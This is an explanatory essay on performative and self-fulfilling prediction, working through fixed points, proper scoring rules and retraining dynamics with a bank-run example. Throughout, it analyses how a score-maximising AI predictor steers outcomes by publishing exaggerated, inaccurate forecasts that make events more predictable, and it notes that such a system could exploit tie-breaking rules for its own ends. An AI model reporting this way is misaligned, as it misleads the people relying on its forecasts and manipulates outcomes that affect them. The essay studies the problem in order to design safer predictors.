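# Whether a predictor that models its own influence will select self-fulfilling fixed points

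## What makes a prediction self-fulfilling, and what is a fixed point?

A self-fulfilling prediction is a forecast that comes true because people heard it and acted on it. The name comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a fictional bank in 1932 that is solvent and well run until its depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail. They queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms more depositors, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton contrasted this with predictions about the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit.

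Many ordinary forecasts affect the outcomes they predict. A lender that rates an applicant as a likely defaulter charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast that a road will be clear sends drivers onto it, which makes it busier. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave this effect its name in machine learning. A prediction is performative when it changes the thing it predicts.

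A forecaster who understands all this may have to choose among several different answers, each of which would turn out accurate if published. The same problem arises for AI systems built to make predictions, since a capable one may represent the effects of its own forecasts. Explaining whether such a system will choose answers that make themselves true, and by what process, requires a few definitions, which are easiest to learn from the example of a bank.

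### The bank run as a curve

Suppose a newspaper's AI system publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and depositors read the figure before deciding whether to withdraw. Write p for the published probability, and f(p) for the probability that the run actually has once depositors have read p. The function f is the response map. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, used this setting with a particular curve:

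f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Some values, worked out from the formula:

| Published forecast p | Resulting chance of a run f(p) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 77.2% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

If the newspaper publishes 30%, depositors are calmer than the forecast implies, and the chance of a run is about 25%. If it publishes 75%, they are a little more frightened than the forecast implies. At 10%, 60% and 90%, the forecast equals the resulting chance. A prediction with this property, f(p) = p, is called a fixed point, and it is accurate after its own effect has occurred. For example, substituting p = 0.6 into the formula makes the middle bracket 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the whole product is zero and f(0.6) = 0.6. Similarly, 10% and 90% each make one of the other brackets zero.

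The smooth curve with three crossings is invented, though useful for the arithmetic, and real banks are sturdier than Merton's. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, assembled newspaper records of 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934. Strong banks did suffer runs, especially after bad news about the economy or other banks, but they seldom failed. Of the 53 runs on national banks that newspapers attributed to misinformation or confusion, 11% ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent. Rumours therefore rarely destroy sound banks. This is somewhat less of a problem for the example, because its forecast is of a run rather than a collapse.

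### Scoring the forecaster

Anyone who trains or pays a forecaster needs a way to mark the forecasts. A scoring rule does this by assigning a number to each pair of forecast and outcome. Under the logarithmic rule the forecaster receives ln p if the run happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. If the true chance of a run is q, the expected score is

S(p, q) = q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

With its sign reversed, this is the loss that developers minimise when they train large language models to predict text. Under the quadratic rule the forecaster receives 2p − p² − (1 − p)² if the run happens and 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² if it does not, which gives an expected score of

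S(p, q) = 2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − p² − (1 − p)².

Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that for any fixed q, reporting q gives a higher expected score than reporting anything else. For the quadratic rule, the derivative of the expected score with respect to p is 4(q − p) when q is fixed, so the score rises until p reaches q and falls afterwards. If the true chance is 60%, a forecast of 60% scores 0.52 on average and a forecast of 90% scores 0.34.

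This argument depends on q staying fixed as p varies. That is true for comets, but when depositors read the forecast, q is f(p) and changes whenever p does. "The best-scoring forecast" can then mean two different things, and most of the confusion about performative prediction comes from switching between them.

A prediction p\* is performatively stable if no other forecast would score better against the chance of a run that results from publishing p\*. In symbols, p\* maximises S(p, f(p\*)) over p, with f(p\*) held fixed. A prediction is performatively optimal if no other forecast would score better when each is scored against the chance of a run that it would itself produce. In symbols, it maximises S(p, f(p)) over p.

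For probability forecasts under a strictly proper rule, a prediction is stable exactly when it is a fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson prove this in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. If p\* is a fixed point, the resulting chance f(p\*) equals p\*, and a proper rule makes p\* the best report against it. Conversely, if p\* is the best report against f(p\*), then p\* = f(p\*), because under a strictly proper rule the only best report against f(p\*) is f(p\*) itself.

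An optimal prediction need not be a fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues showed this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With numbers filled in, one case of their example has the response map f(p) = 0.65 + 0.1p, so the forecast has only a slight effect on the coin. The one fixed point is 72.2%, but the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 75%, after which the coin has a 72.5% chance of landing heads. The 75% forecast misses the true chance slightly, but it makes the coin a little more predictable, and the expected squared error is 0.2000 instead of 0.2006. The gain is tiny, but a procedure that searches for the best score will choose 75%. If the forecast has no effect on the coin, the optimal forecast and the fixed point are the same.

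Stability is also easier to verify than optimality. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that you can certify a model as stable by looking only at that model and the data it induces. To certify it as optimal, you have to know how the world would have responded to every alternative. In general, neither property implies the other.

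### Does a fixed point always exist?

For some decades, social scientists suspected that a fixed point often does not exist. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people's reactions can falsify them. If the forecaster corrects for the reaction, people react to the corrected forecast, and so on without end.

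Two papers answered him in 1954. Herbert Simon's paper dealt with election polls, and *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with forecasts of a market price. Both used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology which implies that a continuous map from a closed interval into itself maps at least one point to itself. For a single probability, this can be shown without topology. The gap f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0, since no probability is below zero, and it cannot be positive at p = 1, since no probability is above one. If f has no jumps, the gap must therefore be zero for at least one p from 0 to 1. For the bank, the gap starts at +8.1 points, ends at −5.4 points, and crosses zero three times.

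This holds even when people do the opposite of what the forecast suggests. Take f(p) = 1 − p, where a high forecast makes a run unlikely. If a forecaster publishes 20%, the chance of a run becomes 80%. If they then correct the forecast to 80%, the chance becomes 20%, and they are stuck in Morgenstern's regress. But 50% is a fixed point, and a forecaster who knows the curve can publish it immediately. Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem is about whether an accurate forecast exists. They had to insist on this in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) because the philosopher Roger Buck had taken the theorem to be about a series of corrected forecasts that eventually matches how the public responds.

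Even if an accurate public forecast exists, forecasters may never find it, because the curve is hard to know. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster needs to know every equation of the market, including the one for how much suppliers believe the forecast. If suppliers believe it a little less, the curve changes and so does the fixed point.

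*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), an article in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, tried to refute Simon's use of the theorem. A smooth curve is an idealisation for votes, which come in whole numbers, but this is less of a problem when forecasting a probability, which can take any value between 0 and 1. A more troubling result comes from Jordan (1980), *On the predictability of economic events*, which modelled a whole exchange economy under uncertainty. It found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

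Even for a single probability, a fixed point may not exist if the actual probability does not vary continuously with the forecast. Suppose the central bank lends to the troubled bank only if the published forecast of a run is 50% or more. The chance of a run is 10% with the loan and 90% without it. Every forecast below 50% therefore leads to a 90% chance of a run, and every forecast of 50% or more leads to a 10% chance. No forecast matches the probability it produces, because the curve jumps over the diagonal without touching it. Threshold rules like this are common in public policy.

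Perdomo proved that a forecaster who may randomise can be accurate on average however outcomes respond to the forecast, even if the response jumps, and can learn to do so efficiently. In the central bank's case, the forecaster could toss a coin each day to choose between forecasts of 49.9% and 50%. Runs would then occur on half of the days, as the forecasts imply. Each forecast would still miss the actual chance of a run by 40 points, so this is a weaker kind of accuracy than a fixed point provides.

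If the slope of f is smaller than 1 in size everywhere, Banach's theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point. There can't be two, because applying f would leave them the same distance apart, and a curve that shallow always brings points closer together. The condition means that the public's reaction must be smaller than the change in the forecast that caused it. The bank's curve breaks this condition around the middle crossing. At 60% its slope is 1.225, so each extra point in the forecast adds more than a point to the chance of a run, which makes a second and third accurate forecast possible.

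### True, accurate, self-fulfilling

People often run together three things that the definitions keep apart.

A prediction is true if the event turns out as the forecaster said it would. Because this depends on only one outcome, a prediction can be true by luck. A newspaper that publishes a 30% chance of a bank run and adds "so probably no run" will most likely be right, even though 30% is not a fixed point of the bank's curve.

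Whether a published number is a fixed point depends only on that number and the curve f, not on the outcome. A fixed point can exist even when the prediction has no influence. If f is constant, as it is for the comet, the only fixed point is the probability of the event, and a predictor that reports it is accurate in the ordinary sense.

A self-fulfilling prediction is a fixed point that is accurate because it was published, when publishing a different prediction would have led to a different outcome. All three of the bank's fixed points are self-fulfilling. The 72.2% in the coin example is too, but it is the only accurate answer there, so the worry about which self-fulfilling prediction the forecaster will pick does not arise.

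Writers define "self-fulfilling" differently. Oesterheld and colleagues apply it to every fixed point, including the comet's. Merton's definition is narrower than both theirs and the one used here, because it requires the prophecy to begin as a false belief, which the behaviour it evokes then makes true. This involves a comparison with a world where nobody made the prophecy, which f alone can't provide because it gives the chance of a run only for forecasts that depositors have read. A philosophical article, *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, drops Merton's requirement and requires only that the outcome come about through people's use of the prediction. For example, a teacher told to expect a pupil's success may set harder exercises, and the pupil may do well because of them. On this account the prediction is self-fulfilling even if the pupil would otherwise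 have found some other motive and done equally well. The definition used here refers to other published answers because a predictor choosing among answers needs to consider how the outcome would differ under a different one.

### What "select" can mean

A world model is the part of a predictor that represents how events come about, including the effects of published answers. A predictor with such a model cannot look up the chance of a bank run and report it, because that chance depends on which report the depositors read. An answer is accurate only if it matches the chance of a run after depositors have read it, and in the bank example three answers do.

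Saying that the predictor "selects" one of the three fixed points can mean different things. One possibility is that the result depends on where the predictor starts. Suppose it begins with a provisional answer and repeatedly revises it to match the result its world model predicts, without ever comparing a calm bank with a panic. From 30% the revisions move down towards 10%, and from 75% they move up towards 90%. Treutlein and Hudson note that the fixed point reached by this sort of procedure depends on its starting point and its details.

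The predictor may instead choose by score, working out what would follow from each candidate answer and giving the one with the highest expected score. An accurate forecast of probability p earns an expected quadratic score of p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest at 50% and rises towards certainty, so some accurate answers score higher than others. A predictor that chooses this way is steering, which means it picks an answer for the outcome it brings about as well as for its accuracy. A preference for predictable outcomes is enough to cause steering, even if the predictor has no other preference about whether a bank run happens.

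Finally, people may write an explicit rule, outside the predictor, to make the choice. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design of this kind. The predictor supplies probabilities, including the probability that releasing a given answer will cause some specified harm. Ordinary code around it, called the scaffold, then uses a stated threshold to decide whether to release the answer. The threshold doesn't rank answers, so if 10%, 60% and 90% all passed it, someone would still have to write code to rank them.

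## Does a predictor that maximises its expected score report a fixed point?

A predictor that maximises its expected score usually does not report a fixed point. If the newspaper's AI system knows the bank's response map and publishes the figure with the highest expected quadratic score, it will publish 100%. The chance of a run is then 94.6%, so the forecast is wrong by more than five percentage points, although the system could have been exactly right by publishing 90%.

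Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected penalty in a way that explains this choice. They use the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome (1 for a run, 0 for no run) and ranks forecasts exactly as the quadratic score does. If the chance of a run is q, a forecast of p has an expected penalty of

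(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Here (p − q)² is the forecaster's squared error, and q(1 − q) is the variance of the outcome, which remains even for someone who knows q exactly. A forecaster of comets cannot change the variance, so it can lower the penalty only by reducing the error. With the bank, q is f(p), so the forecast changes both. At 90% the squared error is zero and the variance is 0.090. At 100% the squared error is 0.003 and the variance is 0.051. The forecast of 100% is less accurate, but it makes depositors more predictable, so the total penalty falls from 0.090 to 0.054.

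### The derivative at a fixed point

The same thing happens under other proper scoring rules. To show this, Oesterheld and colleagues use a general form for such rules that the statisticians Gneiting and Raftery published in 2007:

S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p).

G(p) is the score that a forecaster expects when its forecast p is accurate, and G is strictly convex. If the forecaster publishes p and the true chance is q, its expected score is the height at q of the tangent to G at p. The tangent at q touches the curve there, and every other tangent passes below the curve at q, so when q is fixed the forecaster maximises its expected score by reporting q. For the quadratic score, G(p) = p² + (1 − p)², so G′(p) = 4p − 2 and G″(p) = 4.

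Now let the forecast affect the outcome, by putting f(p) in place of q. Differentiating with the product rule gives

G′(p) + G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)(f′(p) − 1),

and the lone G′(p) cancels, leaving

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p).

Call G″(p)(f(p) − p) the accuracy term. It pulls the forecast towards the chance that results from it, and at a fixed point it is zero. The influence term, G′(p)f′(p), is generally not zero there. If it is positive at a fixed point, the forecaster can raise the expected score by publishing a slightly higher figure, and if it is negative, by publishing a slightly lower one. (Stop-gradient training, which treats the outcome as given, drops the influence term and keeps the accuracy term.)

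At the bank's 90% fixed point, G′ is 1.6 and the slope of the response map is 0.64, so the influence term is 1.02. Raising the forecast by one point adds about 0.01 to the expected score. At the 10% fixed point, G′ is −1.6 and the slope is 0.4, so the term is −0.64 and the forecaster gains by lowering the forecast. Depositors respond in the direction of the forecast at both points, so a more extreme forecast makes their behaviour more certain.

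When people react against a forecast, the forecaster gains by understating the probability. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) considers an election in which supporters stay at home if their candidate seems certain to win, so a very confident forecast brings the race closer to even. In his calculations, the best forecast for a favourite was lower than the candidate's actual chance of winning. The forecaster now understates instead of overstating, but the misreport still makes the result easier to predict.

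For a fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% to be the best report, the influence term must be zero there. This can happen because the forecast has no effect at the margin (f′ = 0), or because the fixed point is at the minimum of G, which is 50% for the quadratic score. With the contrary public of f(p) = 1 − p, for example, the fixed point of 50% is also the best report. If the fixed point were 51% and the slope were still −1, the best report would differ from the fixed point.

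### The best report for the bank

The table gives expected scores for several forecasts, calculated from the formulas for the response map and the two scoring rules. Higher scores are better under both rules.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 | −0.316 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | −0.673 |
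| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | 0.880 | −0.252 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 | minus infinity |

Under the quadratic score, the two outer fixed points tie at 0.82, but other reports near each one score higher. The best low forecast is about 3%. Among high forecasts, the score keeps rising as the forecast approaches 100%, which is the best report overall.

Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster's best report is about 97.3%, which is 3.6 points above the resulting chance of a run. A forecast of 100% would incur an infinite penalty in the 5.4% of cases where no run happens. The error is smaller than the quadratic score's 5.4 points, but it looks more serious when stated as odds. The forecast implies odds of about 36 to 1 on a run, while the actual odds are about 15 to 1. That difference would matter to someone using the forecast to price insurance against the bank's collapse.

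The newspaper's readers could correct for the exaggeration if they knew the response map f, but then they could work out the fixed points themselves and would have much less need of the forecaster. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows f and that the person paying for the forecast doesn't. To that person, a report of 100% could come from many different response maps, with different actual chances of a run.

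### Is the bank a special case?

Oesterheld and colleagues prove two theorems that strongly suggest this result is not limited to unusual response maps or badly chosen scoring rules.

Their first result covers every strictly proper scoring rule. Given any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response map that has slope less than 1 everywhere and that probability as its only fixed point, but under which some other report scores better. The proof starts from the case where every forecast comes exactly true, so that f(p) = p and a forecast p scores G(p). Because G is strictly convex, some forecast beats the given probability by a definite margin. Tilting the response map very slightly can make the given probability the only fixed point. This changes the scores only slightly, so the other forecast still scores better even though it is no longer quite accurate.

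For example, take f(p) = 0.85p + 0.09, whose only fixed point is 60%. Reporting 60% earns an expected quadratic score of 0.52. Reporting 100% raises the event's probability to 94% and earns 0.88. So the problem can arise even when there is only one fixed point.

That theorem shows only that bad cases exist, but the other shows that they are typical in a certain sense. Suppose the response map is a random smooth curve, and at any given forecast no particular combination of height and slope has a positive probability. Then, with probability 1, no report strictly between 0% and 100% is both a fixed point and the best-scoring report, because the curve would have to satisfy two exact conditions at the same point, and a random smooth curve almost never does.

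How well this applies to real forecasts depends on whether their response maps resemble random smooth curves. For example, a forecast that nobody reads has a flat response map, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. But if a forecast has some influence, there is no obvious reason for that influence to be zero exactly at the accurate answer.

The theorem also leaves out forecasts of exactly 0% and 100%. If publishing 100% made a run certain, 100% would be a fixed point with a quadratic score of 1, the highest possible, so the predictor would report it. A score maximiser therefore does select a self-fulfilling fixed point when it can make an outcome certain by announcing it.

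### How large is the error?

Setting the derivative to zero gives the error of a best report strictly between 0% and 100%:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

The error therefore depends on how strongly people respond to the forecast at that point and on the shape of the scoring rule. If the best report is 0% or 100%, the same expression gives an upper limit on the size of the error. For the quadratic score, G′/G″ is p − ½, which is at most ½ in size. If a one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by at most L points, the error, measured as a probability, is therefore at most L/2. For the logarithmic score, the limit is about 0.22L. When L is 0.1, these limits are 5 and about 2 percentage points.

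Chan solved the case in which the response map is a straight line. If the slope is α, the fixed point is p\*, and α is below one half, the best report under the quadratic score is

p\* + α(2p\* − 1)/(2 − 4α),

cut off at 0% or 100% if it would fall outside that range. (This leaves out the audits that Chan adds to his model.) With a slope of 0.1 and a fixed point of 72.2%, the formula gives 75%, which agrees with the coin that Perdomo and colleagues used. As the slope approaches one half, the denominator shrinks to zero and the exaggeration grows very quickly. From one half upwards, the score has no peak in the middle, and the best report is always 0% or 100% unless the fixed point is exactly 50%. With a slope of one half and a fixed point of 60%, the predictor reports 100% and the actual chance is 80%. This is a large error for a fairly ordinary amount of influence.

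A report can also be close to the chance it produces but far from a fixed point. If the slope is at most L, and L is less than 1, the distance from the best report to the fixed point is at most the report's error divided by 1 − L. When L is near 1, this allows almost any distance. In their appendix, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response map whose only fixed point is 80%, with a slope of 0.97 below that point and a flat line above it. A score maximiser publishes 0%, which makes the actual chance 2.4%. That forecast earns a quadratic score of 0.952, compared with 0.68 for the fixed point.

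Oesterheld and colleagues estimated the usual size of these errors by running simulations with five possible outcomes instead of two. They drew 1,000 random linear response maps, found the best report under the quadratic score for each, and dropped 52 runs that had not finished within two minutes. In the remaining 948 cases, the mean straight-line distance from the report was 0.100 to the resulting probabilities and 0.152 to the fixed point. Moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of 0.1.

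The error varied a good deal around these averages. In a quarter of cases the report was within 0.044 of the fixed point, and in another quarter it was more than 0.21 away. Errors tended to be larger when the forecast had more influence, but the correlation was only moderate (0.31). They also tended to be larger when the fixed point was further from giving all five outcomes equal probability, and this correlation was somewhat stronger (0.41).

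These figures come from invented worlds in which the forecast often has a lot of influence. For each of the five outcomes, a random map draws a separate set of outcome probabilities that applies if the predictor reports that outcome with full confidence. A forecast of next month's rainfall has far less influence. Still, the simulations suggest that the error needn't be negligible when influence is substantial, and that the report usually ends up near a fixed point.

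### Which fixed point does it end up near?

When there are several fixed points, the predictor's choice among them matters more than an error of a few percentage points. The bank's depositors will care much more whether the newspaper publishes a figure near 10% or near 90% than whether the figure should have been 90% or 97%.

At a fixed point the forecast is accurate, so its score is G(p). Since G is strictly convex, its value at an average of several points is below the average of its values at those points. Oesterheld and colleagues use this in their appendix on preferences among fixed points to show that a fixed point that is a weighted average of others never scores highest. For a single probability, the best-scoring fixed point is therefore always the lowest or the highest. The bank's 60% lies between 10% and 90%, so every strictly proper rule scores at least one of those two higher.

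Under a symmetric scoring rule, such as the quadratic or logarithmic score, the fixed point furthest from 50% has the highest expected score of all the fixed points, so the predictor favours the accurate forecast that leaves the least uncertainty.

In the bank example, 10% and 90% are equally far from 50%, so this preference can't separate them. The choice depends instead on how depositors respond to more extreme forecasts. A forecast of 100% raises the chance of a run to 94.6%, but no forecast can reduce it much below 8%. The score maximiser chooses panic only because it can make panic slightly more certain than calm. A small change in the curve would reverse the choice, which would matter enormously to the depositors but hardly affect the predictor's score.

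### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

The error equals f′ times G′/G″, so a designer could reduce it by finding a scoring rule for which G′/G″ is tiny everywhere. This is possible when there are only two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule, which for a single probability has G′(p) = e^(Kp) for some large number K. Differentiating multiplies this by K, so G′/G″ is 1/K at every forecast. The error is therefore at most L/K, and the designer can make it as small as they like by raising K.

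For the bank, the steepest slope of the response map is about 1.245, so K has to be 124.5 to guarantee an error of at most one point. The best report is then about 91.3% and the resulting chance of a run is about 90.8%, which reduces the error from 5.4 points to half a point.

The drawback of this rule is that the stakes vary enormously from one probability to another. The penalty for a given small misreport is about 250,000 times larger when the true chance is 60% than when it is 50%. You could not sensibly pay a person this way, with cents at stake for one forecast and thousands of dollars for another. A machine-learning system trained on such scores would have almost no incentive to get the low probabilities right. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a comparable guarantee has the same defect. If you hold the strength of influence fixed and demand ever smaller errors,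 the ratio between the largest and smallest stakes grows exponentially, even among middling probabilities.

The repair fails with three or more outcomes. For any given limit on the forecast's influence, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an error below a certain level. When the limit is small, that level is at least proportional to it.

The reason is geometric. A forecast over three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and G is a bowl-shaped surface above it. An accurate forecast would earn the same score anywhere along a contour line of this surface. Suppose that sliding the forecast sideways along a contour pushes the actual probabilities uphill, towards a region where scores are higher. The sideways error lowers the expected score very little, because the surface is level in that direction, and the uphill shift in the probabilities raises it. Making the bowl steeper doesn't help, since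 any convex surface over the triangle has a contour with a fairly straight stretch where this can happen. With two outcomes there is no sideways direction, which is why the exponential rule works there. Most forecasts of interest, including a language model's predictions of the next word, have more than two possible outcomes.

Even with two outcomes, the exponential rule makes the predictor accurate but not indifferent between accurate forecasts. The rule's G rises with p, so the highest fixed point always gets the best score, and for the bank that is the panic at 90%. A designer could flip the rule so that G falls with p, and the best report would then be about 9.5%, with an actual chance of about 9.8%. That would be good for this bank only because the question was about a run. If the newspaper had asked for the probability that the bank stays safe, the flipped rule would favour the panic.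 Someone therefore has to know in advance which answer is good and word every question accordingly.

Other proposals change how the forecaster is paid. Chan suggests constant pay combined with audits, where the expected penalty grows with the distance between the forecast and the truth. The forecaster then gains nothing from a predictable world. But the auditor must be able to tell how far off the forecast was, and Chan admits it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has several predictors compete on questions about what would follow from each possible action.

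Boeken and colleagues have a more direct solution, which is to remove the variance from the penalty and charge the forecaster only for the error. This is impossible with a single outcome, because one bank run can't tell you whether its probability was 60% or 90%. With two or more independent outcomes under the same forecast, it can be done. If r is the share of n cases in which the event happened, the penalty is

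(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

This estimate can be inaccurate in any particular case, and even negative, but its average is exactly (p − f(p))². Computing it takes only two cases under the same conditions. The expected penalty is then zero at every fixed point and positive for every other forecast, so the best reports are exactly the fixed points. The method suits a daily traffic forecast better than a warning about one particular bank, because a run on that bank can't be repeated under the same conditions.

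This removes the reward for making the world predictable, but the predictor still has to choose between 10%, 60% and 90%, which now score equally well. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that a capable system could learn to exploit whatever rule breaks such a tie for its own ends. He would have the system report a range instead of a single number, with the range defined so that the system has nothing to decide. In simple cases, and if people's reactions are suitably monotone, the range runs from the chance of the event when the system gives no information to the fixed point that repeated revision would reach from there. If the bank had a 30% chance of a run without any forecast, the answer would be "between 10% and 30%". But a designer can't easily train a score maximiser to give such answers, because proper scoring rules are hard to construct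 for forecasts that are sets.

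## Which fixed point does training for accuracy arrive at?

Most training for accuracy compares a forecast with what happened and moves the forecast closer to that, rather than searching for the best-scoring forecast. If a forecaster trained this way settles on an answer, that answer is a fixed point, and which one it is depends on where the forecaster started. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts below 60% ends at 10% and one that starts above 60% ends at 90%, regardless of which is better for the depositors.

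### Treating the outcome as given

Suppose a developer trains the newspaper's AI system on old records of banks, each labelled with whether a run happened. The labels stay the same whatever the system answers, so it can improve its score only by matching them. Treutlein and Hudson point out that such a system may learn a good model of the world and match its forecasts to that model without learning to use its forecasts to change outcomes.

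Training can also treat an outcome as given when the forecast did affect it. Suppose the system publishes a forecast, depositors respond, and the developer then adjusts the system. The usual adjustment depends on how the score would have changed if the forecast had been slightly different and the outcome the same. Machine-learning software has a command for this, called "stop-gradient" or "detach", which makes the software treat a quantity as a constant when it calculates derivatives. Applied to f(p), the command leaves only the accuracy term in the derivative of the expected score,

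G″(p)(f(p) − p).

If G″ is positive, this is zero only where f(p) = p. Training can therefore settle only at a fixed point, which under a strictly proper rule is the same as a stable prediction.

In practice the developer sees only whether a run happens, not its probability f(p). Treutlein and Hudson show that if the developer differentiates the score of each outcome, the adjustment still equals the accuracy term on average, though individual adjustments are noisy.

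### Retraining in the bank example

The simplest procedure is full retraining. The newspaper publishes p, observes enough cases to learn the resulting chance f(p), publishes that figure next, and repeats. The table shows where this leads, according to the bank's response map, from four starting values of p.

| First forecast | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
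| 30% | 24.6% | 11.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 59% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 51.9% | 13.5% |
| 61% | 61.2% | 62.7% | 67.0% | 85.8% |
| 75% | 77.2% | 85.2% | 89.3% | 90.0% |

The starts at 59% and 61% are two points apart, and after twenty rounds they have led to forecasts 72 points apart.

The slope of f explains this. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the forecast's distance from that point by roughly the slope there. At 10% the slope is 0.4, so each round removes about 60% of the distance. At 90% it is 0.64, so convergence is slower. At 60% it is 1.225, so any small distance grows by more than a fifth each round. A forecast of exactly 60% would be accurate and stay there, but any slight disturbance would move it away. Full retraining therefore converges to a fixed point from nearby if the slope there has an absolute value below 1, and from any starting forecast if that holds along the whole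 curve.

A developer can also take small steps, moving the forecast only a fraction s of the way from p to f(p) each time. Each step multiplies the distance from a fixed point by about 1 + s(f′ − 1). If the slope f′ is below 1, however negative, a small enough s keeps this factor between 0 and 1. Treutlein and Hudson prove that stop-gradient training converges locally under this weaker condition.

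The difference between full retraining and small steps matters when people react against a forecast. Suppose each one-point rise in the forecast lowers the probability of the outcome by two points, so that f(p) = 1.5 − 2p, cut off at 0% and 100%. The fixed point is 50%. Full retraining from 45% gives 60%, then 30%, then 90%, and soon swings between 0% and 100% forever. If the forecaster moves only a fifth of the way each time, the forecast goes from 45% to 48%, 49.2% and 49.7%, and settles at 50%. In the bank example, small steps lead to the same two fixed points as full retraining, only more slowly.

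The choice of strictly proper scoring rule doesn't affect which fixed point training reaches. Under any such rule, the best report against f(p) is f(p), so full retraining follows the same path. With small steps, the rule changes the speed but not the direction. By contrast, the score maximiser's choice between calm and panic can depend on the rule.

Which fixed point training reaches depends instead on history. If the newspaper bases its first forecast on records from a quiet decade, the forecast will probably be low, and the bank will end up calm. If the records come from a decade of crises, the same procedure may lead to panic. Luck also matters near the boundary at 60%. Suppose the newspaper publishes 58% and estimates the result from only 100 similar banks. Each bank's chance of a run is 57.5%, but there is about a 27% probability that more than 60 of them suffer runs, which would put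 the next forecast above the boundary. People who know the curve could deliberately steer toward the calm outcome by making sure that the first forecast is well below 60%.

### Models with many parameters

A real forecasting model has many parameters and answers many questions, so a single slope can't describe its influence. Perdomo and colleagues give a condition that covers this case, using three quantities:

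- ε is the sensitivity of the world. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the data they induce differ by at most εd. (The difference between the data is the earth mover's distance, the least amount of probability, times the distance moved, that turns one distribution into the other.)
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters change.
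- β is the smoothness of the loss, a maximum for how quickly its gradient changes with the parameters or the data.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and full retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

For a single probability under squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is the steepest slope of f, so the condition is that this slope is below 1 in absolute value. For the bank, the steepest slope is about 1.245, so the theorem does not apply, as you'd expect with three fixed points. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is missing. For example, if the loss is linear in the parameter, even a very weak influence can make retraining alternate between two extremes forever.

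A theorem in the same paper shows that the stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart if changing a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L units. For one probability under squared error, L is 1 and γ is 2, so the bound is ε. In the coin example, the influence has a slope of 0.1, so the two answers can be at most 10 points apart, and they are actually 2.8 points apart. When influence is weak, it hardly matters whether training finds the stable answer or the optimal one. For the bank, the bound is uninformative because it is more than 100 points, and two probabilities can't be further apart than that.

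*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares releasing a model after every adjustment to its parameters with making many adjustments between releases, as developers do. Both methods converge to the stable model if ε is below γ/β. In the paper's experiments, releasing after every adjustment generally worked better when the model had little influence, and waiting worked better when it had a lot. Above the threshold, gradient descent can fail whatever the step size. This doesn't contradict the result about small steps, because ε measures the size of the influence but not its direction. Small steps can make a forecaster settle when the influence pushes strongly against the forecast, as in the example with a slope of −2, but not where the slope is above 1.

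Even if a stable model exists, it may be too hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that just above the threshold, finding an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. This holds even for a quadratic loss and linear effects. It may be a problem for a large model, but not for a single probability with a continuous response map, because you can close in on a fixed point by repeatedly halving an interval.

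In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid this difficulty by letting the forecaster pick at random among several models. The forecaster's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, judged on the same outcomes. An algorithm has no regret if its average regret shrinks to zero. They prove that if you run any such algorithm and then choose at random among all the models it produced, the mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would do much better on the data that the mixture induces. Ordinary gradient descent has no regret if the loss is convex.

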